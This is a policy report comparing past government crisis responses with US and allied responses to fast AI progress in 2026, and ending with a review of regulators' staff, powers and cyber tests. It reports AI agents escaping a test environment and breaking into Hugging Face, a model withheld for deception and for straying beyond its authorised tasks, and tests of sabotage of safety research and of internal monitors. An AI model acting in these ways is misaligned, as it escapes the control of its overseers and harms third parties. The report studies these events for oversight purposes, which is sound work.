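The United States handled testing for the virus badly, as Shulman's example of the faulty CDC test shows, but it helped produce vaccines at record speed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine within days and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. In May the government launched Operation Warp Speed, and on 11 December the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

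Warp Speed saved time mostly by doing at once what companies normally do in sequence. A company usually waits for good trial results before it pays for mass production, because most experimental vaccines fail. Warp Speed removed that wait by having taxpayers bear the loss if a vaccine didn't work. Pfizer took no Warp Speed money for its research, but it had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on the vaccine succeeding.

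The government did not weaken the trials to save time. The trials of the first two vaccines enrolled more than 70,000 volunteers in total. In October the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose. This pushed any authorisation past the presidential election, although the White House wanted a vaccine sooner.

The programme also had a long head start. Researchers had worked on this type of vaccine for decades, and studies of MERS, a related virus, had shown how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines imitate. In 2004, Congress had given the FDA a general power to authorise products in an emergency. Almost everybody involved also wanted the programme to succeed, since companies, officials and both parties stood to gain from a working vaccine.

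The United States did worse at vaccinating people, the step it had prepared for least. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then, largely because states and hospitals did not have the staff or money ready. Britain's government lost time in February 2020 but was later the first in the world to approve a tested COVID-19 vaccine. Both governments' performance varied by task, so it makes little sense to call either one competent or incompetent overall.

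### The bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and the Manhattan Project

In September 2008 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, lent $85 billion to AIG one day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. It could act fast because it had held emergency lending powers since 1932. Buying the banks' bad assets required a new law. Two Treasury officials had sketched a plan for such purchases in April, so the department could send Congress a three-page proposal within five days. The House of Representatives voted down an expanded version, share prices plunged, and four days later Congress passed a longer law with more oversight.

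Within two weeks, the Treasury decided that buying assets would be too slow and bought shares in the banks instead, which the law was broad enough to allow. The Congressional Budget Office later put the programme's net cost at about $31 billion, compared with the $700 billion Congress had authorised. Critics objected that the programme did far more for banks than for homeowners, and that it taught large banks to expect another rescue.

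Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, with one senator voting against it. The drafters worked quickly partly because law enforcement agencies had wanted many of the powers for years. From 2006 the government used the Act's section on business records to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

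That correction took nine years, mainly because the programme was secret until 2013. Other parts of the Act have a better reputation, particularly those that let intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information. A hasty law can contain both good and bad measures, and secrecy makes it harder to tell them apart.

The Manhattan Project started slowly, though it is famous for its speed. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, the government set up a committee and gave it $6,000 for research. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. When one of them, Marcus Oliphant, visited Washington that August, he found that the committee's chairman had locked the British reports in a safe without showing them to its members. The Army set up the project 34 months after Einstein's warning, and its scientists tested a bomb 35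 months after that.

The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb, but it continued after its original reason, fear of a German bomb, was gone. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost nobody else did. A national AI project started out of fear of a rival could be just as hard to stop if the fear proved mistaken.

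### Ordinary rules and crisis laws

American agencies normally take years to write a rule. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that 58 workplace safety standards from 1981 to 2010 took more than seven years on average. An agency has to gather evidence, estimate costs, publish a proposal, answer the public's comments and usually get White House approval.

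Agencies can skip some of these steps in an emergency, but a court may then overturn the rule. In September 2021 President Biden told the workplace safety agency to require vaccination or weekly testing at large companies. The agency issued an emergency standard 57 days later. The Supreme Court blocked it 69 days after that, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority.

Legislation can move faster, but Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks that financial laws passed in a crisis tend to be bad. Her *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* criticises Congress for answering crises with huge expansions of regulation while seeming oblivious to the costs. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that a crisis prompts legislators to act before anyone knows what caused it, so they adopt ready-made measures that fit the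 problem poorly. Markets then change in ways that expose further flaws, but the American system of checks and balances makes the law hard to repeal, so regulation keeps accumulating.

In a presentation, Romano (2024) reported evidence that crises are associated with new financial laws and that these laws differ significantly in their regulatory impact from laws passed in calmer times. This supports part of her argument but does not show that crisis laws are worse, because a law that adds a lot of regulation may be correcting earlier rules that were too weak.

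*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes Romano's explanation of major financial laws and objects to treating panicked overreaction as their main cause. Deposit insurance is a good example of a crisis law that worked. Congress created it in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and fewer than 100 failed in 1934. The measure was ready to use because members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills for such schemes over the previous half-century. Romano is right that legislators in a crisis use whatever is available, but the quality of the result depends on who prepared it and how well.

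Her remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that this would let legislators review the law once people are calmer and know more. The PATRIOT Act is a mixed precedent. Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005 and then made 14 of them permanent. The section behind the phone-records programme was one of the two that kept an expiry date, and that date forced the vote that ended the programme in 2015.

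During an intelligence explosion, a clause that took effect after four years would be useless. A review every few months would suit the pace better, but it would also give opponents repeated chances to end a safeguard that was working.

### What carries over to AI

Governments moved fastest when they already had the legal power to act, had a plan, and agreed about the danger. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG overnight because nobody had to pass a law or argue about whether the company was failing. In February 2020, British ministers had the powers they needed to respond to Covid, but no plan for using them. Roosevelt's officials had two years to act, but they were not convinced that an atomic bomb was possible. An intelligence explosion looks more like the bomb case than the AIG case, because experts disagree about whether it will happen at all.

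The fastest successes are also an imperfect guide because in them governments lent, bought and built. AIG wanted the loan, and vaccine makers wanted the orders. To slow AI research, a government would have to stop companies from doing something they want to do. That is closer to imposing a lockdown, which Britain delayed in 2020 until its ministers believed they had no choice.

Faster responses were not reliably better or worse. The PATRIOT Act and Britain's first distancing advice each took 45 days, and people now criticise the Act as hasty and the advice as late. The vaccine programme kept its large trials, the slow step that mattered most, and saved time elsewhere. An AI regulator could try to do the same with safety tests, although a two-month wait would matter more if the rest of the field kept advancing at ten times its present pace.

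Governments would also have to learn from their mistakes sooner. In the summer of 2020, the Institute for Government called for a rapid review so that ministers could use its lessons before the second wave of Covid. The public inquiry's report on the UK government's decisions during the pandemic came out in November 2025.

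## What the US government did as AI advanced in 2026

The US government got some practice at responding to fast AI progress in 2026. New models and incidents alarmed officials several times, though there was no intelligence explosion, and what officials did is on the public record. That record is especially relevant because the leading AI developers are American and President Trump will still be in office if an explosion begins in the next two years.

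### From Mythos to an abandoned signing

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said that, on a user's instruction, the model could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered the model only to trusted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Some officials reacted the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones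 Walker.

This was a change of direction for Trump, who on his first day back in office in 2025 had scrapped a requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. CIO Dive reports that Mythos forced the administration to reconsider the government's role in evaluating new models.

By May the White House had a draft executive order. Most of it told federal agencies to protect their own computer systems. The disputed part would have let developers volunteer a powerful model for government review for up to 90 days before its wider release. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air, the White House cancelled the signing.

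David Sacks had phoned the President that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worries that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of the American lead.

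Bessent was reportedly among the officials who took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, wanted more than the order offered. Days before the planned ceremony, he and more than 60 other figures on the populist right urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also describes much of Trump's movement as favouring regulation. According to Tech Policy Press, opponents of regulation had been losing the internal debate for five weeks before they reversed the outcome in one night of phone calls.

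Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the abandoned ceremony. The main change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that some industry officials had wanted 14 days and that the final version gave the Commerce Secretary a say. CSIS thinks the 30 days were probably a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the industry.

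Sacks praised the signed order. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he responded to fears of an "FDA for AI" by noting that the order expressly forbids a new licensing scheme. But the leaked May draft also contained that clause, so the clause doesn't explain why the draft failed and the signed order succeeded. The shorter review is a more likely reason.

### How the June order works

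*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

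Just Security points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though many news reports described them as a review before public release. The partners could then have the model to themselves indefinitely, so the public might wait much longer than a month. But a developer can skip the whole process, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

Companies have some incentives to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide for clients, that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. CSIS doubts the order will change much in practice, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

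Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who later co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that he also criticised the lack of clear guidance on what would happen if reviewers found a threat. Finding a danger in a voluntary review would not give the government any new power to stop the release.

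The order would be even less useful in an intelligence explosion. Its tests measure hacking ability, which is weak evidence of whether a model can automate AI research. Like other rules tied to release, it does not cover internal deployment.

The order was also slow to take effect. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), a collection of expert comments, Raul Brens Jr. puts the gap between the Mythos announcement and the government's coordinated response at roughly two months. He asks whether a 30-day review gives institutions enough time when the fastest rulemaking took about 60 days. The full lag was longer, because the order only told agencies to design the review. Their deadline was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*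 (2026), about four months after the announcement. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, those four months would bring more than three years of progress at today's pace.

Trump moved faster to increase the government's own use of AI. On 5 June he signed a memorandum that told national security agencies to adopt AI more quickly and revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

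### A break-in and a letter in July

In July OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Mythos had shown what a malicious user might do with AI, but in this case nobody had told the agents to attack. The June order did not protect against the incident because OpenAI was running the agents internally and had not submitted them for release.

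Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about security months before the break-in. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A government inspector with an employee's access might have heard those concerns, but there was no such inspector, so officials had to rely on the company to act on them.

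On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the Mythos announcement and the break-in, the letter directly concerned the process that could cause an intelligence explosion. The signatories wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them, and conditional rules are based on the same reasoning.

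The government responded slowly to both the break-in and the letter. In the second week of September, at least five weeks after the disclosure, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in. An outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials limit the pace of development, appeared almost four months after the letter.

### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before 2030 or soon after. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action.

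Members of Congress disagreed on what to do. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

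The heads of AI companies also asked for regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, names Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those seeking more government oversight. Trump led the opposition. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" President, and he called the issue a "hoax". He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

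The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, but that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution that would reach a vote.

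The Associated Press contrasts this with 2008 and 2020, when a Republican President and congressional Democrats acted together quickly. Both parties could see banks failing or people dying in those crises, whereas in September 2026 they were judging a forecast, and the President denied there was an emergency. One senior Democrat also dismissed Coxon, telling Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

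### The White House accord

Johnson had said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to a meeting. It took place over lunch at the White House on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, and produced a one-page agreement. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though it is also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the people who signed with Trump as Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

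Each company made four commitments:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It will also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. Independent outsiders will evaluate them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will review reports on them.

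Zuckerberg did most of the drafting. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support. Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text. The government thus responded quickly partly because one of the companies it was supposed to oversee had drafted most of the response.

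The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because the companies promised to watch for dangers during training, before a model is ready for release. The promise about hacking also addresses what happened at Hugging Face. But none of the four commitments limits how fast a company may automate its research, and the progress reports go to the company's own board.

The accord also has no timetable and no penalties to make a company comply. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and says that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." He also called the accord "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary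 AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

He also argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. That approach might work against criminals who use AI, but it fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, because the attackers were AI agents and the people responsible for them hadn't intended an attack.

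Trump issued an executive order on the same day. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order renamed AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies.

### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, asked the Senate to pass a short bill on AI safety. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

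Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and described AI development as a race with China.

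Cruz said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about the procedure was reasonable, since the bill didn't have a number yet, and the PATRIOT Act shows what can get into a law that few people have had time to examine. But Congress had already had time to study AI. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, and little came of it.

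Giving judges a role could also protect companies from the arbitrary use of power that critics of strong state action fear. But in an emergency, a judge would have to rule within days. Cruz's own bill with Thune and Klobuchar was not ready, so his objection left the accord as the only new federal safeguard agreed that day.

Warner's bill would have improved on the accord mainly by making some duties compulsory. The reporting rule would have covered an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but the 45-day rule, like the June order, did not apply to internal use. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, it would have needed approval from the House, whose Speaker opposed new rules, and from a President who had just chosen self-regulation.

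Some senators expected another chance after the elections. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, said the Senate should come back early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the matter in the session between the elections and the new year. In November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. By 5 December lawmakers had put forward the three more detailed bills on frontier AI, but none had become law.

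### The case for voluntary rules

The administration's central argument is that America leads China in AI and would risk that lead by delaying its own companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a 90-day review has a real drawback, because a company that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't. They also accept that a reasonable person could think the security benefit is too small to justify the delay. The administration's argument is weaker against a 30-day review, and even weaker against a duty to report incidents, which need not delay a release.

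China's own rules complicate the argument. Matt Petit, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, says that Chinese regulators require safety evaluations before release and check models for political alignment, and that the government then pushes approved models quickly into industry. Mandatory review can therefore coexist with an ambitious national AI programme, although it's unclear how much faster China might move without it.

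Voluntary rules also have advantages unrelated to China. Officials can start without waiting for a new law, and they can change the tests as models change. Britain's AISI tests frontier models through voluntary cooperation, which Levi and colleagues describe as a more established role for government than the American framework. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, wanted the industry to work out what rules it could operate under and Congress to turn some of them into law, which the accord allows.

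Even some people sympathetic to self-regulation had doubts about the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours less regulation, called it a positive step in many ways but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

The best evidence that companies can restrain themselves came the day before the lunch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a flagship release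 even though no federal rule required it to hold the model back. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reports that the postponement came as safety concerns and calls for a slowdown were growing.

The shelving was only one decision, and OpenAI made it under unusual pressure, while facing Hawley's investigation and a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. A few months earlier, when there was less public attention, its executives had reportedly pushed for faster testing despite their staff's concerns. The shelving is therefore good evidence that a company can stop, but weak evidence that it would do so without public scrutiny.

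Schatz doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety above their share price. A careful company that waits can also lose customers to a rival that takes more risks. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who contributed to the collection and formerly worked on AI policy at the White House, can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market rather than waiting for a federal review. A mandatory rule would reduce that temptation by making competitors wait too, which may be why several chief executives were asking for one.

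### How well the government responded

The main responses can be set beside the events that prompted them:

| Warning event | Later federal action | Lag | New legal duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Executive order, 2 June; review due by 1 August | About two months; about four | None |
| Hugging Face break-in, disclosed in July | Hawley's investigation, second week of September; accord, 29 September | At least five weeks; at least 60 days | None |
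| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, 28 July | Accord, 29 September, with no limit on pace | 63 days | None |
| Anthropic insiders' warnings, 8 September | Accord, 29 September | 21 days | None |

Officials learned of each danger largely because someone in the industry chose to reveal it. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and employees wrote the letter and the September posts. CAISI may have learned more in private through its testing agreements. But neither the June order nor the accord required a company to tell the government if its own research was accelerating.

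The government took longer to decide than it needed to. Officials spent weeks negotiating the May draft, then one adviser stopped it with a phone call, and the President signed a similar text 12 days later. Twelve days is a short delay for a government, but if AI were advancing ten times as fast as it is today, it would make what is now four months of progress in that time. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried that, as the episode showed, the White House had no reliable process for settling disagreements about AI.

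They predicted that, without one, the White House would improvise under pressure when a serious AI-based cyber threat arrived, and would probably overreach. It did improvise in September, but it underreacted, adopting a pledge that committed the companies to little. A government can evidently be alarmed and still prefer the mildest option available, contrary to what Schubert and Aschenbrenner would lead one to expect. Their prediction could still come true after a worse shock, or if officials believed that China was about to overtake the US.

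The government had mixed success carrying out its decisions. After the accord, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for the promised external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A more ambitious plan, a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

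It was also unclear which agency was in charge of testing. On 6 May CAISI's parent agency announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement without explanation. The June order then gave the NSA the job of testing models' hacking abilities, which had been part of CAISI's work. DeBlanc-Knowles warned that companies might not know which agency to deal with. The NSA's tests are classified, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how good they are.

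Voluntary measures may have become less voluntary in practice. The administration blocked the Glasswing expansion before any order existed. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill requiring approval before release as turning the administration's existing approach into law. If that is accurate, Sacks was right that a voluntary review could become something like licensing. But informal control lacks the safeguards of a licensing law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has called government access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless".

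The administration corrected one mistake in June 2026, when Trump sought early access to new models and partly reversed his January 2025 decision to stop collecting safety test results. The reversal took more than 16 months and came only after a company announced a model with alarming abilities. The accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023, in which leading developers agreed to test their systems before release. Three years later, most of the same questions about enforcement remained.

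### What the warnings changed

People took early warnings more seriously in 2026 than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Mythos led an administration hostile to AI regulation to ask for early access to new models. Nitansha Bansal, who also contributed to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, thought the June order might mark a shift from "AI innovation at all costs" to "AI innovation with caution". The September warnings brought the heads of the leading developers to the White House within three weeks. By then, politicians as far apart as Sanders and Bannon were speaking at the same conference on AI.

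Most of the practical response, however, went into defence against hacking. The June order created a clearinghouse for the government and companies to coordinate fixes to software flaws, and directed agencies to hire more cybersecurity specialists. This was sensible, since Mythos was a cybersecurity warning. It also fits the prediction in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that an AI-assisted attack would mostly create demand for AI-assisted defence. Officials did much less about the danger described in the July letter than about the one they had seen demonstrated.

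The Hugging Face break-in may have its largest effect in court. Lawyers have filed a class-action suit against OpenAI in California, arguing that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. If they win, developers would have a strong financial reason to contain their internal agents, whatever Congress does. But the case will probably take years, and a settlement could leave the question of liability open.

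Several politicians who wanted action also seemed to expect that it would take a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press. The break-in and the insiders' warnings had evidently not been alarming enough to produce a law. An intelligence explosion might not cause such a moment until late, because much of it would be faster research inside a few companies.

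Delay can also make earlier work useless. On 29 September Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force.

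## Whether the agencies have the staff, access and powers they need

Congress could pass a law within weeks if enough of its members were alarmed, but an agency would then have to carry it out. That agency would probably be CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Britain has AISI, the European Union has the AI Office, and China divides the work among several bodies. An intelligence explosion would leave these agencies little time to grow, so they would have to start with roughly the people and powers they have now.

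### Staff, money and powers

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is small. A letter from members of the House of Representatives, published by ARI (2026), puts its budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal (2026) of NIST, gives $11 million and reports that the administration asked Congress for $28 million for 2027.

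The administration evidently values CAISI, because the same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added, but NIST's work on quantum technology and biotechnology would shrink too. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work and would add 34.

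Britain's AISI said in 2025 that its budget was £66 million a year, about eight times that of America's CAISI, even though the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI or fund research instead of supervising models.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay for senior technical staff | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel or block |
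|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 93 positions in 2026 across all NIST's AI work | $10–11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Federal ceiling just under $200,000 | Voluntary agreements with five developers | None |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £66 million in 2025 | Up to £145,000 in 2025 | Voluntary agreements | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Part of the Commission's wider digital budget | EU civil-service scales | Can demand access in order to evaluate a model | Can demand documents, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and impose fines |
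| Chinese bodies | No single agency, so no single figure | No single figure | No single figure | Security assessment before many public launches | Can refuse or suspend a public service |

Agencies find it harder to hire because AI companies pay more. AISI gives its most senior researchers a special allowance that more than doubles their normal salary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Agencies can still attract people who care more about the work than the money. They can also offer the chance to test several rival developers' models before release, which no company can.

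CAISI gets access to companies' models through agreements that either side can end. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar promises. AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says its job is to inform policy and supply technical tools, which it can do without powers over companies. But a developer that had just made a breakthrough in automated research would have more reason than usual to keep outsiders away.

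China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees the whole internet. Since August 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer generative AI to the public. It can act quickly. In July 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi four days after the company listed in New York. But the 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public, so they don't cover automated research. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together research institutions and represents China abroad, but it isn't a regulator.

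CAISI's priorities may matter as much as its size. NIST (2026) lists its five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, winning foreign acceptance of American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Automated research is not among them. However, the 2027 budget request includes money for "assessing the state of AI progress", which could cover automated research if CAISI's leaders chose to interpret it that way.

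### What the agencies can measure

An agency's test results are the best public evidence of its technical skill. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and during 2026 it made its hacking tests much harder. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. According to AISI, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

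AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness for models to find in earlier networks, but it planted none in this one.

AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about a third of the time and well under half the cost of GPT-6 Astra's.

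AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. But the test is fairly realistic for developers, who sometimes use models with reduced safeguards inside the company, and for thieves, who could remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

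AISI did the measurement well. It used outside experts, disclosed its setup error, and could point to an older model's failures to show that the network was not trivially easy. It was less good at forecasting. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI had misjudged the trend before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded that pace too.

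At a doubling time of 4.7 months, AI hacking ability doubles about once while AISI builds a test like Zero Energy. If progress were ten times faster, hacking ability would double more than ten times in that period, and the test would be useless before anyone ran it. An agency would then need tests that it could make harder within days, perhaps by using AI to build them. Each run of the test costs only $168, so even CAISI could afford thousands.

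Under the voluntary system, AISI also could not have delayed the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of the model began on 10 November and lasted four days. OpenAI launched it within days, and the public learned the results about two weeks later. OpenAI had itself given the model its highest rating for cyber risk, so in this case AISI and the company agreed about the danger.

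CAISI's public record is thinner. In 2025 it found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. CAISI has stopped publishing such evaluations, which makes it harder to judge. Senator Ted Budd has asked the White House to let it resume publishing them, according to his office.

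Both agencies are strongest at testing models' hacking ability, which is much easier to test than the speed of research inside a company. AISI has come closest to testing research speed. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also worked with some developers to attack their internal monitoring systems and see what those systems would miss.

### AISI's July incident

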